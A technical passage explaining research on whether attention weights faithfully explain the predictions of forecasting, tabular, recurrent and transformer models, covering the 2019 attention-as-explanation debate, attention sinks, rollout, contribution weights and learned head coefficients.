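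The weights are also relative to a group, because the model handles past inputs, known future inputs and fixed characteristics separately, and the weights in each group sum to one. Three of the four datasets that Lim and colleagues used had only one fixed characteristic, such as the customer's identity, so its weight was 1.000 and would have been even if the characteristic were useless.

A recurrent network then mixes information across time steps, and an attention layer weights the results. Transformers normally have several attention heads, each with its own weights and value vectors, so no single set of weights describes the layer. Lim and colleagues made all the heads share the same value vectors, so the average of the heads' weights is exactly the weight that the layer applies to each time step's vector. But the recurrent network has already put earlier hours into that vector, so the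 weight on 6 p.m. yesterday applies to a mix of that hour and earlier ones rather than to the 6 p.m. demand alone. The recurrent network's output also takes a second path around the attention layer, so yesterday's demand could affect the forecast even if its attention weight were zero.

The attention weights showed sensible patterns, such as daily peaks for electricity and road traffic. When Lim and colleagues replaced these weights with learned constants and retrained the model, errors in predicting the 90th percentile rose by an average of more than 6%. Doing the same with the variable weights raised the errors by an average of more than 4%. This suggests that letting the weights vary from case to case improves the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the variables with the largest weights are the most important.

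Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, tested that more directly. They generated an artificial electricity demand series and calculated the true importance of each variable by applying Shapley values to the generating process. Neither the past nor the future variable weights resembled the true importances, nor did any linear combination of the two. Two variables that were pure noise also received weight.

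The noise result is weaker than it looks, because softmax gives every variable some weight and the noise variables' vectors may have been close to zero. The comparison also assumes that a model that forecasts accurately uses the variables the same way as the process that generated the data. Hertel and colleagues were also testing their own rival method. But the Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast this series as well as any model they tried, so poor learning probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

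Some newer designs have better reported results. *CVTA* (2026) forecasts several variables measured at irregular times. The paper tests its weights by setting the three largest to zero, rescaling the rest and measuring the change in error, then doing the same with the three smallest, and concludes that the weights are faithful. However, removing large weights greatly changes all the others, as it did with "film", while removing tiny weights changes little whatever their vectors contain. The test therefore shows that the weights affect the forecasts, but it is weak evidence that they show which variables supplied the information.

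### Models that take a whole table as input

Tabular foundation models use attention on a larger scale. The best-known family is TabPFN, which its developers train once on a huge number of artificial tables. It can then make predictions for a new table without further training. A lender would give it the rows of 100 past applicants with their decisions, and Ana's row without a decision. The network would return a prediction for Ana in a single pass.

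TabPFNv2 turns each cell of the table into a vector and alternates between two kinds of attention. Row attention mixes information between applicants within a column, such as Ana's debt and other people's debts. Column attention mixes information within an applicant's row, such as Ana's debt and her savings. After a few rounds, the vector for Ana's debt may contain information about her savings and the other applicants.

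The row weights are the better candidate for an explanation. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among the past cases, weighting each vote by the attention in a late layer. The largest weight for a new case averaged 0.925. Across 49 datasets, the correlation between this vote and the model's probabilities averaged 0.89. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights in that layer equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has given for RETAIN's weights, because it comes from changing the weights in a working model.

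The vote still only approximates the model. It was about five percentage points less accurate, and it matched the model less well when there were many classes. Biloš and colleagues say the rule is meant to describe the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

Even with a perfect match, Ana would learn only which past applicants most influenced her result, not whether the model linked her to them because of their debts, their savings or some combination. The network learns its own measure of similarity, which simple distances between its final vectors don't reproduce. A method that used those distances to find the nearest past cases agreed with the model on only about half of the test cases.

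The same reading does not work for other models of this kind either. Biloš and colleagues found that TabICLv2, which is about as accurate, never concentrates its attention on a few rows. It behaves as if it compares a new case with the average of each class. A vote based on its attention weights was about 40 points less accurate than the model itself.

Column weights seem closer to the reasons an applicant wants, since they concern features. The best evidence in their favour comes from *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026). In artificial tables with two informative features and up to 510 random ones, the informative features always received the most attention. In a smaller table with six random features, SHAP also ranked the two informative ones far above the rest, and in the same order as the attention weights.

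But in the same small table, attention in the third layer went mostly to the known outcomes. It spread across the features in the middle layers and settled on the informative ones only by the last layer, so a user would have to know which layer to read. The tables were also easy, because two features mattered and the others were noise. Any reasonable measure of importance would have picked out those two. Hu and Ghelichi didn't alter the weights to see whether the predictions changed.

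Another, more practical obstacle is that a column in the network may not correspond to a column in the table. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) explains that TabPFNv2 by default groups features together, adds new ones and may remove some. These steps had to be turned off before attention could be read as feature importance. The paper then averages the weights over all cases, heads and layers, although it acknowledges that the weights vary substantially between them.

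Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, intervened on the column attention of a later version, TabPFN-2.5. They used a table with three features, a, b and c, and the outcome a × b + c. In the first layer, two of the three heads concentrated their attention equally strongly. Removing one of them had the largest effect of any head in any layer, about five times that of the next head, while removing the other had almost no effect. They studied only two artificial datasets, so these heads may play different roles elsewhere, but one case is enough to show that a head with sharply focused attention can be unnecessary for the prediction.

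*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that most work on interpreting tabular models has relied on post hoc importance scores, which don't show how a model reaches its output. A lender that used TabPFN today would probably have to use such scores to explain why it refused Ana, even though the network calculates thousands of attention weights in making its prediction.

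## The 2019 experiments on attention as explanation

In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether attention weights show what a text classifier relied on. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, in which a final layer turns the attention layer's weighted sum into a decision. Two pairs concluded that the weights do not reliably show this, and the third disputed part of the evidence. Similar tests are still used. For example, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) masks the words that an explanation ranks highest and tracks how the prediction changes.

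### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's outputs, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, tweets, question answering and other language tasks. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words each. In one, the model predicted whether a summary was labelled with the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

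They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (word pairs ranked in the same order − word pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all word pairs

A correlation of 0.4 means that two measures agree on the order of 70% of the pairs.

For recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. In simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were lower in recurrent networks because these networks' vectors mix information from the whole text.

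Low correlations could also come from noise. Most words in a 2,000-word summary have nothing to do with diabetes, so their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores was usually much higher than the correlation of either with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Irrelevant words should have lowered that correlation too.

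They also said that neither measure should be treated as ground truth. Leave-one-out gave both of Ben's reasons a score of zero, so attention weights that disagree with it may be right. The correlations therefore only give reason to doubt attention weights as explanations, and the experiments that changed the weights provide more direct evidence.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether changing attention weights changes a network's output, as changing the lender's debt threshold changes who gets a loan. They kept a trained network's vectors and final layer fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. The network gave the hostile film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. The changes were similarly small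 for many other texts, even when a single word had most of the weight.

Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For classification, they allowed the probability to move by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ × sum of αᵢ ln(αᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ × sum of βᵢ ln(βᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (αᵢ + βᵢ) / 2

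The divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. If two heatmaps have part of their weight in common and the rest on different words, the divergence is about 0.69 times the part that differs.

The search often found attention weights that differed from the original weights by nearly the maximum possible amount. For the hostile review, the new weights produced a heatmap that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", but the model's output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "was" and "waste" can't both be responsible for the prediction, and that it is therefore misleading to present either heatmap as the reason for it.

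Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights on these changed the predictions a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. This is probably because a few words almost guarantee the diagnosis, so the predicted probability drops when their weights are reduced. When a summary contains no such words, the model can predict "no diabetes" with almost any weights. A heatmap must still highlight some words in these cases, even though the prediction depends on the absence of others.

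This exception also shows a weakness of the correlation test. The average correlation with gradients was 0.38 for the diabetes cases and 0.47 for the others, so it was lower in the group where the weights mattered more.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

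Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some models applied attention to all the words at once. Others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In this second group, Serrano and Smith changed only the weights on sentences.

Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two items' weights tended to be close, as one would hope. But the difference in effect was often tiny even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of documents, although most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

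Redundancy partly explains this. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it, just as either of Ben's problems is enough for a refusal. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items in order, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. If a ranking puts both of Ben's problems first, the decision changes after two removals, but it takes more if the ranking puts his savings first.

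They compared the order given by attention with a random order and with two others. One used the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the other multiplied that gradient by the weight. The three-word review from the previous section shows why these can do better. Suppose the network calls a review negative when its output is above 0:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Output after each removal | Removals needed |
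|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | film, waste | 0.57 → 1.67 → −1.00 | 2 |
| Gradient | waste | 0.57 → −0.04 | 1 |

Attention ranks "film" first because it has the highest weight, 0.70, while the gradient ranks "waste" first because the vector for "waste" affects the output most per unit of weight.

Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in trained models. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors mixed information between words, for more than half of the test documents, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order to change the decision. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention order usually did better than a random order, so they called attention a noisy indicator of importance. They did not treat the gradient order as the true ranking of importance either, because removing an even smaller set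 might have changed the decision.

Recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words often kept their decision until most of the words had been removed. In those cases, even a perfect ranking of the words would give a person far too many to consider at once.

The results depended heavily on how widely the vectors mixed information across words. Models that combined each word only with its close neighbours changed their decisions sooner than recurrent ones, and models with no mixing changed sooner still. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked words about as well as the gradient did, or better. This is consistent with the higher correlations Jain and Wallace found for simple networks, and together the two results suggest that much of the problem comes from the layers before attention.

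### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their experiments with altered weights. A network calculates its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so the weights aren't arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words and the output is one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply began as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed.

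Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The first checked whether a task needs attention at all. They trained networks whose attention weights were always equal and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the two news tasks as poor test cases, because attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. This is reasonable if the question is what attention can do at its best. However, a developer could still display a heatmap for such a model, and Jain and Wallace's results are a reason not to believe it.

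Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, replaced the weights after training instead. The table compares the losses in F1, in hundredths. The left column comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks and the others from Tutek and Šnajder's.

| Task | Equal weights throughout training | Equal weights after training | Shuffled weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6.9 | F1 falls to 0 | F1 falls to 0 |
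| Anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Film reviews | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Single sentences, positive or negative | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| News, business or world | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

A network can largely make up for equal attention weights if it trains with them, but it does worse if they replace the weights it has already learned. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that the weights and the rest of the network depend on each other. It also shows that shuffling the weights is more harmful than the "waste" example suggests. Many outputs may barely change, but enough of the others change to lower a film-review classifier's score by 13 points.

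Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention varies by chance by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On single sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. On summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps for those cases less remarkable. This variation also makes such cases harder to explain, because two equally good networks may highlight different words. As with near-optimal trees, each heatmap could still be faithful to its own network.

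### Training a whole model to disagree

To find alternative weights that a real network would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that tries to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, it minimises

loss = difference between the two predictions − λ × difference between the two sets of weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart, at some cost to the predictions.

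Such adversaries exist, and they matched the original networks on both film reviews and diabetes at an average divergence of about 0.41, which could mean moving some 60% of the weight to different words. At a higher divergence of 0.615, an adversary on film reviews still had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, but on diabetes a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights can be manipulated, but that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how much.

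Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test is strong evidence. An adversary trained to copy the original model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and so to have similar attention weights. An equally accurate network that was free to make different mistakes might have weights that differ more. They add that a large divergence doesn't show whether the new weights highlight irrelevant words or another good set of reasons.

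The last test used attention weights as a guide for a simpler model. This model processes each word without seeing its neighbours, then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. If the weights mark useful words, they should help. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
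| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better on all four tasks with the original network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the tasks. The exception was anaemia, perhaps because the adversary's weights there had stayed closer to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took these results as evidence that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

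The adversary that supplied the diabetes weights had an F1 of only 0.690 itself, which makes that result a little less striking. The film reviews give a cleaner comparison, because there the adversary classified as well as the original model, but its weights lowered the simpler model's score to 0.700. So ordinary weights carry information about which words are useful, but a network can also predict accurately with weights that carry very little. Someone who sees only the accuracy and a heatmap can't tell which kind of weights the network uses.

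The guide test also shows only that the words the original network highlighted are useful for the task. The network may not have relied on them, because a recurrent network could have drawn the same information from other positions. Serrano and Smith's removals are better evidence of what the network relied on, because they change the model being explained.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

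Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides an explanation and need not provide the only one. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this. They accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but held that the model should then highlight all of them. They also acknowledged that someone might be content with a sufficient but incomplete explanation.

Ben's refusal has two sufficient reasons and neither refutes the other, so Wiegreffe and Pinter are right in principle. But each of those reasons guarantees the refusal, whereas nobody has suggested that the word "was" guarantees a negative review. An alternative heatmap refutes the original only if we assume that a decision has a single explanation. Even without that assumption, whether the original is correct has to be tested separately.

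Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two different premises. Jain and Wallace relied mainly on the premise that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it must have reasoned similarly. Different explanations for the same text and output are then evidence against the method that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption behind fidelity tests, that two models with the same outputs reach them in the same way. On that premise, a rival heatmap is evidence only if it comes from another complete model, so they trained one.

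Both premises are doubtful. Swapping the lender's two refusal rules changes Ben's explanation but no decisions, and each explanation is faithful to the list that produced it. An adversarial model may likewise make the same predictions as the original but compute them differently. If so, its different attention weights are not evidence against the original's weights as an explanation.

Shuffling the weights requires neither premise if we only ask whether an output depended on which words had the large weights. If no rearrangement changes the output, the output didn't depend on that, even if a trained network would never produce the rearranged weights. A heatmap of that text may still highlight sensible words, but it doesn't show what determined the output.

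The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that an attention layer might be very unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that other kinds of attention might behave better. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversaries exist for some tasks, and that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They thought that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that neither paper had invalidated work on plausible ones.

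The 2019 results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Attention was more informative when the layers before it mixed little information between words, and when a few words were enough to determine the answer.

### Why shuffling often changes little

Later researchers looked for the cause of the weak link between weights and outputs. In the three-word review, the words would give outputs of 0.1, 3.0 and −1.0 on their own, so the output depends heavily on the weights. But suppose a recurrent network spreads the meaning of the whole review across all three vectors, so that their separate outputs would be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The output is then between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are.

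Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in trained networks. For news articles that the network classified correctly, they calculated the probability it would assign to its answer if a single word had all the attention weight. This probability averaged 0.887 across the words, so almost any word's vector was enough for a confident decision. In preliminary experiments, stacking more recurrent layers made the problem worse. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score of a one-layer film-review classifier by 13.4 points, but lowered that of a three-layer classifier by only 1.4.

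Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity of the vectors directly. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text:

conicity = (cos(v₁, mean) + … + cos(vₙ, mean)) / n

The similarity measure is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For film reviews it was 0.69 in an ordinary recurrent network, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. Values on the other datasets ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. When vectors are this similar, averaging them with different weights gives nearly the same result.

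The same similarity may explain why some heatmaps look odd. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, punctuation made up 11% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention. If the vector at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, the network loses little by attending to the full stop, but a reader learns almost nothing from the heatmap.

### Training attention to be more informative

If similar vectors are the problem, training can make them less similar. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity, a measure of this similarity, to the quantity that the network minimises. On film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. They report that shuffling the new weights changed the predictions, and that the weights agreed better with gradients. On single sentences, however, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%, about the same as a network that processes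 each word separately. For a task like that, one could use the simpler network, since its attention is easier to interpret. On Yelp reviews, the new network was more accurate than the simpler one, at 95.4% compared with 92.9%.

Tutek and Šnajder instead penalised the distance between each word's vector after the recurrent layer and its vector before it. The penalty is

(δ / T) × sum over words of (length of hₜ − eₜ)²

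where eₜ is the original vector, hₜ the later one, T the number of words and δ the strength of the penalty. On film reviews, F1 fell only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1 on a scale of 100, but shuffling now cost 43.3 points instead of 13.4. The prediction therefore depends far more on where the weight goes. Tutek and Šnajder regard this fragility as a point in favour of the explanation, but caution that their method is not foolproof. Sensitivity to the weights is necessary for a useful heatmap, but the vectors can still contain some information from other words.

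Researchers can also train attention to match the words that people mark as important. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences in which one party has an opinion of another, or helps or harms it. To test faithfulness, they counted how many words they had to go down the attention ranking to reach the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. On sentences about help and harm that the model classified correctly, this took 8.5 words on average before the training and 2.0 after it. On the sentences about opinions, it still took 17 words after the training, and the words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention, more than the 50% expected from a random ranking.

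People nevertheless preferred the trained weights on the sentences about opinions, so there the training made the explanation more plausible without making it faithful. Zhong, Shao and McKeown suspect that the marked phrases were too long and included words the model didn't need. Accuracy improved on both datasets, so better predictions didn't guarantee faithful explanations either.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each attention weight by a learned score for the word itself, which is the same in every text, and left the vectors unchanged. On the anaemia task, when they ranked words by attention times its gradient, the average number of words they had to remove to change a decision fell from 220 to 44. When they ranked words by attention alone, the share they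 had to remove fell only from 28% to 24%, so the improvement would be hard to see in an ordinary heatmap.

Gradients also help identify the direction of an effect. In Liu and colleagues' violation test, raw attention got the direction wrong in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on news articles. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these figures to 2% and 3%. In the three-word review, this product equals each word's contribution, so it corrects the ranking as well as the sign. But it must be calculated separately, so it is more like a post hoc attribution than an explanation read from the model.

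None of these remedies protects against a developer who wants to mislead, because training can steer attention away from the words a model relies on while keeping its accuracy, according to earlier work described by Tutek and Šnajder.

Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace wrote a paper together in 2020, which Chrysostomou and Aletras list among work on a different approach. In this approach, one part of the model selects a short piece of the text, and another makes the prediction from that piece alone, so by design its output depends only on the selected words. But the first part still reads the whole text and could encode the answer in its choice of words, for example by selecting a full stop in every positive review.

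## Attention weights in transformers and language models

The 2019 experiments mostly involved networks with one attention layer, so each text had a single set of weights. Transformers have many layers with several attention heads each, and they read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each head has its own table of weights, with a row for every token showing how much it draws on each of the others. BERT, an older model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 tables. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which leaves about half of each table empty. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 1,152 tables still hold more than half a billion weights.

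An attention heatmap shows one number per word, but a transformer has multiple attention heads. Whoever makes the heatmap must therefore choose one head or combine them all, and this choice changes which words are shaded.

Information can also bypass attention. A transformer adds each attention layer's result to the vector that entered the layer, so information can travel around the layer on this residual path, which the attention weights don't record. Suppose that attention at the position of "waste" gives all its weight to "film". A reader of the weights might conclude that "waste" has dropped out, but its vector is still there, with information from "film" added to it. After each attention layer, a small network also transforms the vector at every position separately, and the weights don't record that step either.

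### Attention sinks

Much of the attention in these tables goes to positions that carry little information, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. BERT has sinks at the markers that separate pieces of text, and image models have them at patches of plain background.

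A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one, even when the text contains nothing relevant to a head. Suppose a head responds to dates, and a text of ten words contains none. If every word scores 0, softmax gives each a weight of 0.10, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant vectors to the result. If the text also has an opening token with a score of 4.5, that token gets 0.90 of the weight and each word gets 0.01. If the opening token's vector is small, the head then adds almost nothing.

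In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the attention sink at the first position depends on the position and hardly at all on the word. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position. The average across all heads in layers 4 to 11 was 0.563. It was 0.561 after they erased the first token's identity, but 0.017 after they replaced the signal that marks the first position with the signal for the second. Shading on the first word in an attention heatmap may therefore have nothing to do with that word.

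Leaving the first token out of the heatmap would not always solve the problem. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 11 model families and found further sinks in several, mainly Qwen models. These sinks appear in the middle layers, at uninformative tokens anywhere in the text, and last for 2 to 22 layers. They take a significant amount of attention, though less than the first token.

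Some newer designs reduce sinks by adding a gate that scales a head's output depending on the input, so the head can add almost nothing without needing a sink. But Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that a fix for one design may not work in another. They traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts, and models that lack any one of these parts still have sinks.

### Whether sinks are idle

Cunningham and Muça Cirone concluded that a sink actively cancels information from the rest of the text, so its own vector matters more than it would if the sink only absorbed spare attention. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they found that the first token's vectors are short but tend to point away from those of other tokens. The average cosine between them was about −0.2, compared with about +0.2 between pairs of other tokens.

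A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose the other tokens' vectors average to 1 and the first token's vector is −0.1. If the first token has a weight of α, the head's output is

(1 − α) × 1 + α × (−0.1) = 1 − 1.1α

The output reaches zero when α is about 0.91 and is −0.1 at α = 1. If the first token's vector were zero, the output would shrink steadily and reach zero only at α = 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that real outputs were smallest at weights well below 1, as expected from cancellation.

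They also shrank the first token's vectors while the model was running. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vectors got shorter. Shrinking an idle sink should have changed little, so this is good evidence against the strict idle view. It is weaker evidence that the sink's purpose is suppression. Another theory in Su and colleagues' survey treats the sink as a constant that the model adds to its calculations, and removing a constant that the rest of the network had adapted to would also make predictions worse.

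Attention weights greatly overstate how much the first token contributes. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the attention layers' output, according to a measure that also accounts for the vectors being weighted.

### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to turn all the tables into one. It averages the heads in each layer, makes an allowance for the residual path, and multiplies the layers together. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give the formula as

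Â = 0.5 × (average of the heads' tables) + 0.5 × I

R = Â for the last layer × … × Â for the first layer

where I is the table in which every position keeps its own vector.

Suppose a two-layer network collects its verdict on a film review at a separate answer position. In the second layer, this position gives a weight of 0.70 to "film", 0.20 to "waste" and 0.10 to "funny". Rollout halves these to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.50 stays at the answer position. In the first layer, "film" gave 0.30 of its attention to itself and 0.70 to "waste", so after the allowance for the residual path its vector counts as 65% "film" and 35% "waste". If the other positions attended only to themselves in that layer, the totals are

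- film: 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23
- waste: 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.22
- funny: 0.05

The last layer's weights make "film" look three and a half times as important as "waste". Rollout gives the two words about equal importance because it accounts for the mixing in the first layer.

Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual path, but the true split varies between positions and layers. It also does not account for what the vectors contain, and it gives the same map whichever answer one wants to explain.

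Attention sinks make this problem worse in language models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that rollout assigns to it stays there. If every layer sends 70% of attention to the first token, rollout, which halves the attention tables, moves 35% of the remaining weight to that token at each layer. After ten layers, the first token has almost 99% of the total.

### Correcting for length and direction

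Other repairs keep the tables separate but correct each weight for the vector it multiplies. An earlier one, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone credit to Kobayashi and colleagues, multiplies the weight by the vector's length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own contribution weights, whose formula appeared in the section on how attention works, also account for the vector's direction. In the next table, each vector has one entry, so its direction is its sign. The head's output is −0.07 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.43.

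| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening token | 0.70 | −0.1 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| waste | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| funny | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.10 | −0.23 |

Multiplying each attention weight by vector length moves the opening token from first to last in the ranking. The contribution weight for "funny" is negative, which means the word worked against the output. Lengths can't show this because they are never negative.

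In real models, a token's contribution depends heavily on the direction of its vector. For tokens other than the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions. Multiplying the weights by the vectors' relative lengths raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the cosines instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%.

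When a layer has several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each vector with the layer's combined output. The contributions then sum to one across all heads and tokens, so a head that adds little to the layer gets small values. Attention weights can't show this because they sum to one within each head, however little that head matters.

They tested four measures on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using mathematics problems and educational web pages. For each measure, they ranked the tokens in every head. They tested comprehensiveness by setting the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recording the change in perplexity, and tested sufficiency by doing the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. Contribution weights did best and raw attention weights did worst. The two measures that used vector length but not direction fell in between, and adding direction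 brought the largest improvement.

These tests did not allow sinks to be removed. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone did allow it, the sinks were removed first under the attention-based rankings, and the models immediately broke down. They regard this as a fault of attention weights, because sinks carry no meaning. But a large loss in a removal test normally counts in favour of a ranking, and their own experiment showed that the first token's vectors affect the predictions. The main tests therefore show that contribution weights rank ordinary words better, but they don't settle how to rank a meaningless token that the model needs.

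Contribution weights also describe only one layer at a time. The vector at "film" may still contain mostly information from "waste", and a user still has a separate table for every head.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that some heads are more informative than others, whereas averaging the tables treats them all as equally informative. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football match and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. While the model wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

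Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns one coefficient θ for each head. The score for a piece of the text is

score = sum over heads of θ × (attention from the response to that piece)

Suppose there are two heads, with learned coefficients of 2 and 0.1:

| Sentence | Head A | Head B | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the length of the goal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
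| Describes the team's winning streak | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The average puts the wrong sentence first and the AT2 score puts the right one first.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, each with a response the model had written. They ran the model 32 times on each example, each time hiding a random half or so of the tokens by blocking attention to them in every head, and recorded how probable the original response still was. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these effects as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once. Afterwards, AT2 can score a new response from its attention weights in less than half the time a single run takes.

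The natural alternative to AT2 is a LIME-style linear surrogate, which is fitted separately to each response and needs at least 32 additional runs for each one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods on news summaries and on questions about supplied passages. They measured how far the response's probability fell when the five highest-scoring pieces of the input were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing pieces at random. AT2 did about as well as surrogates that used many runs. It consistently beat gradients and averaged attention, which was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

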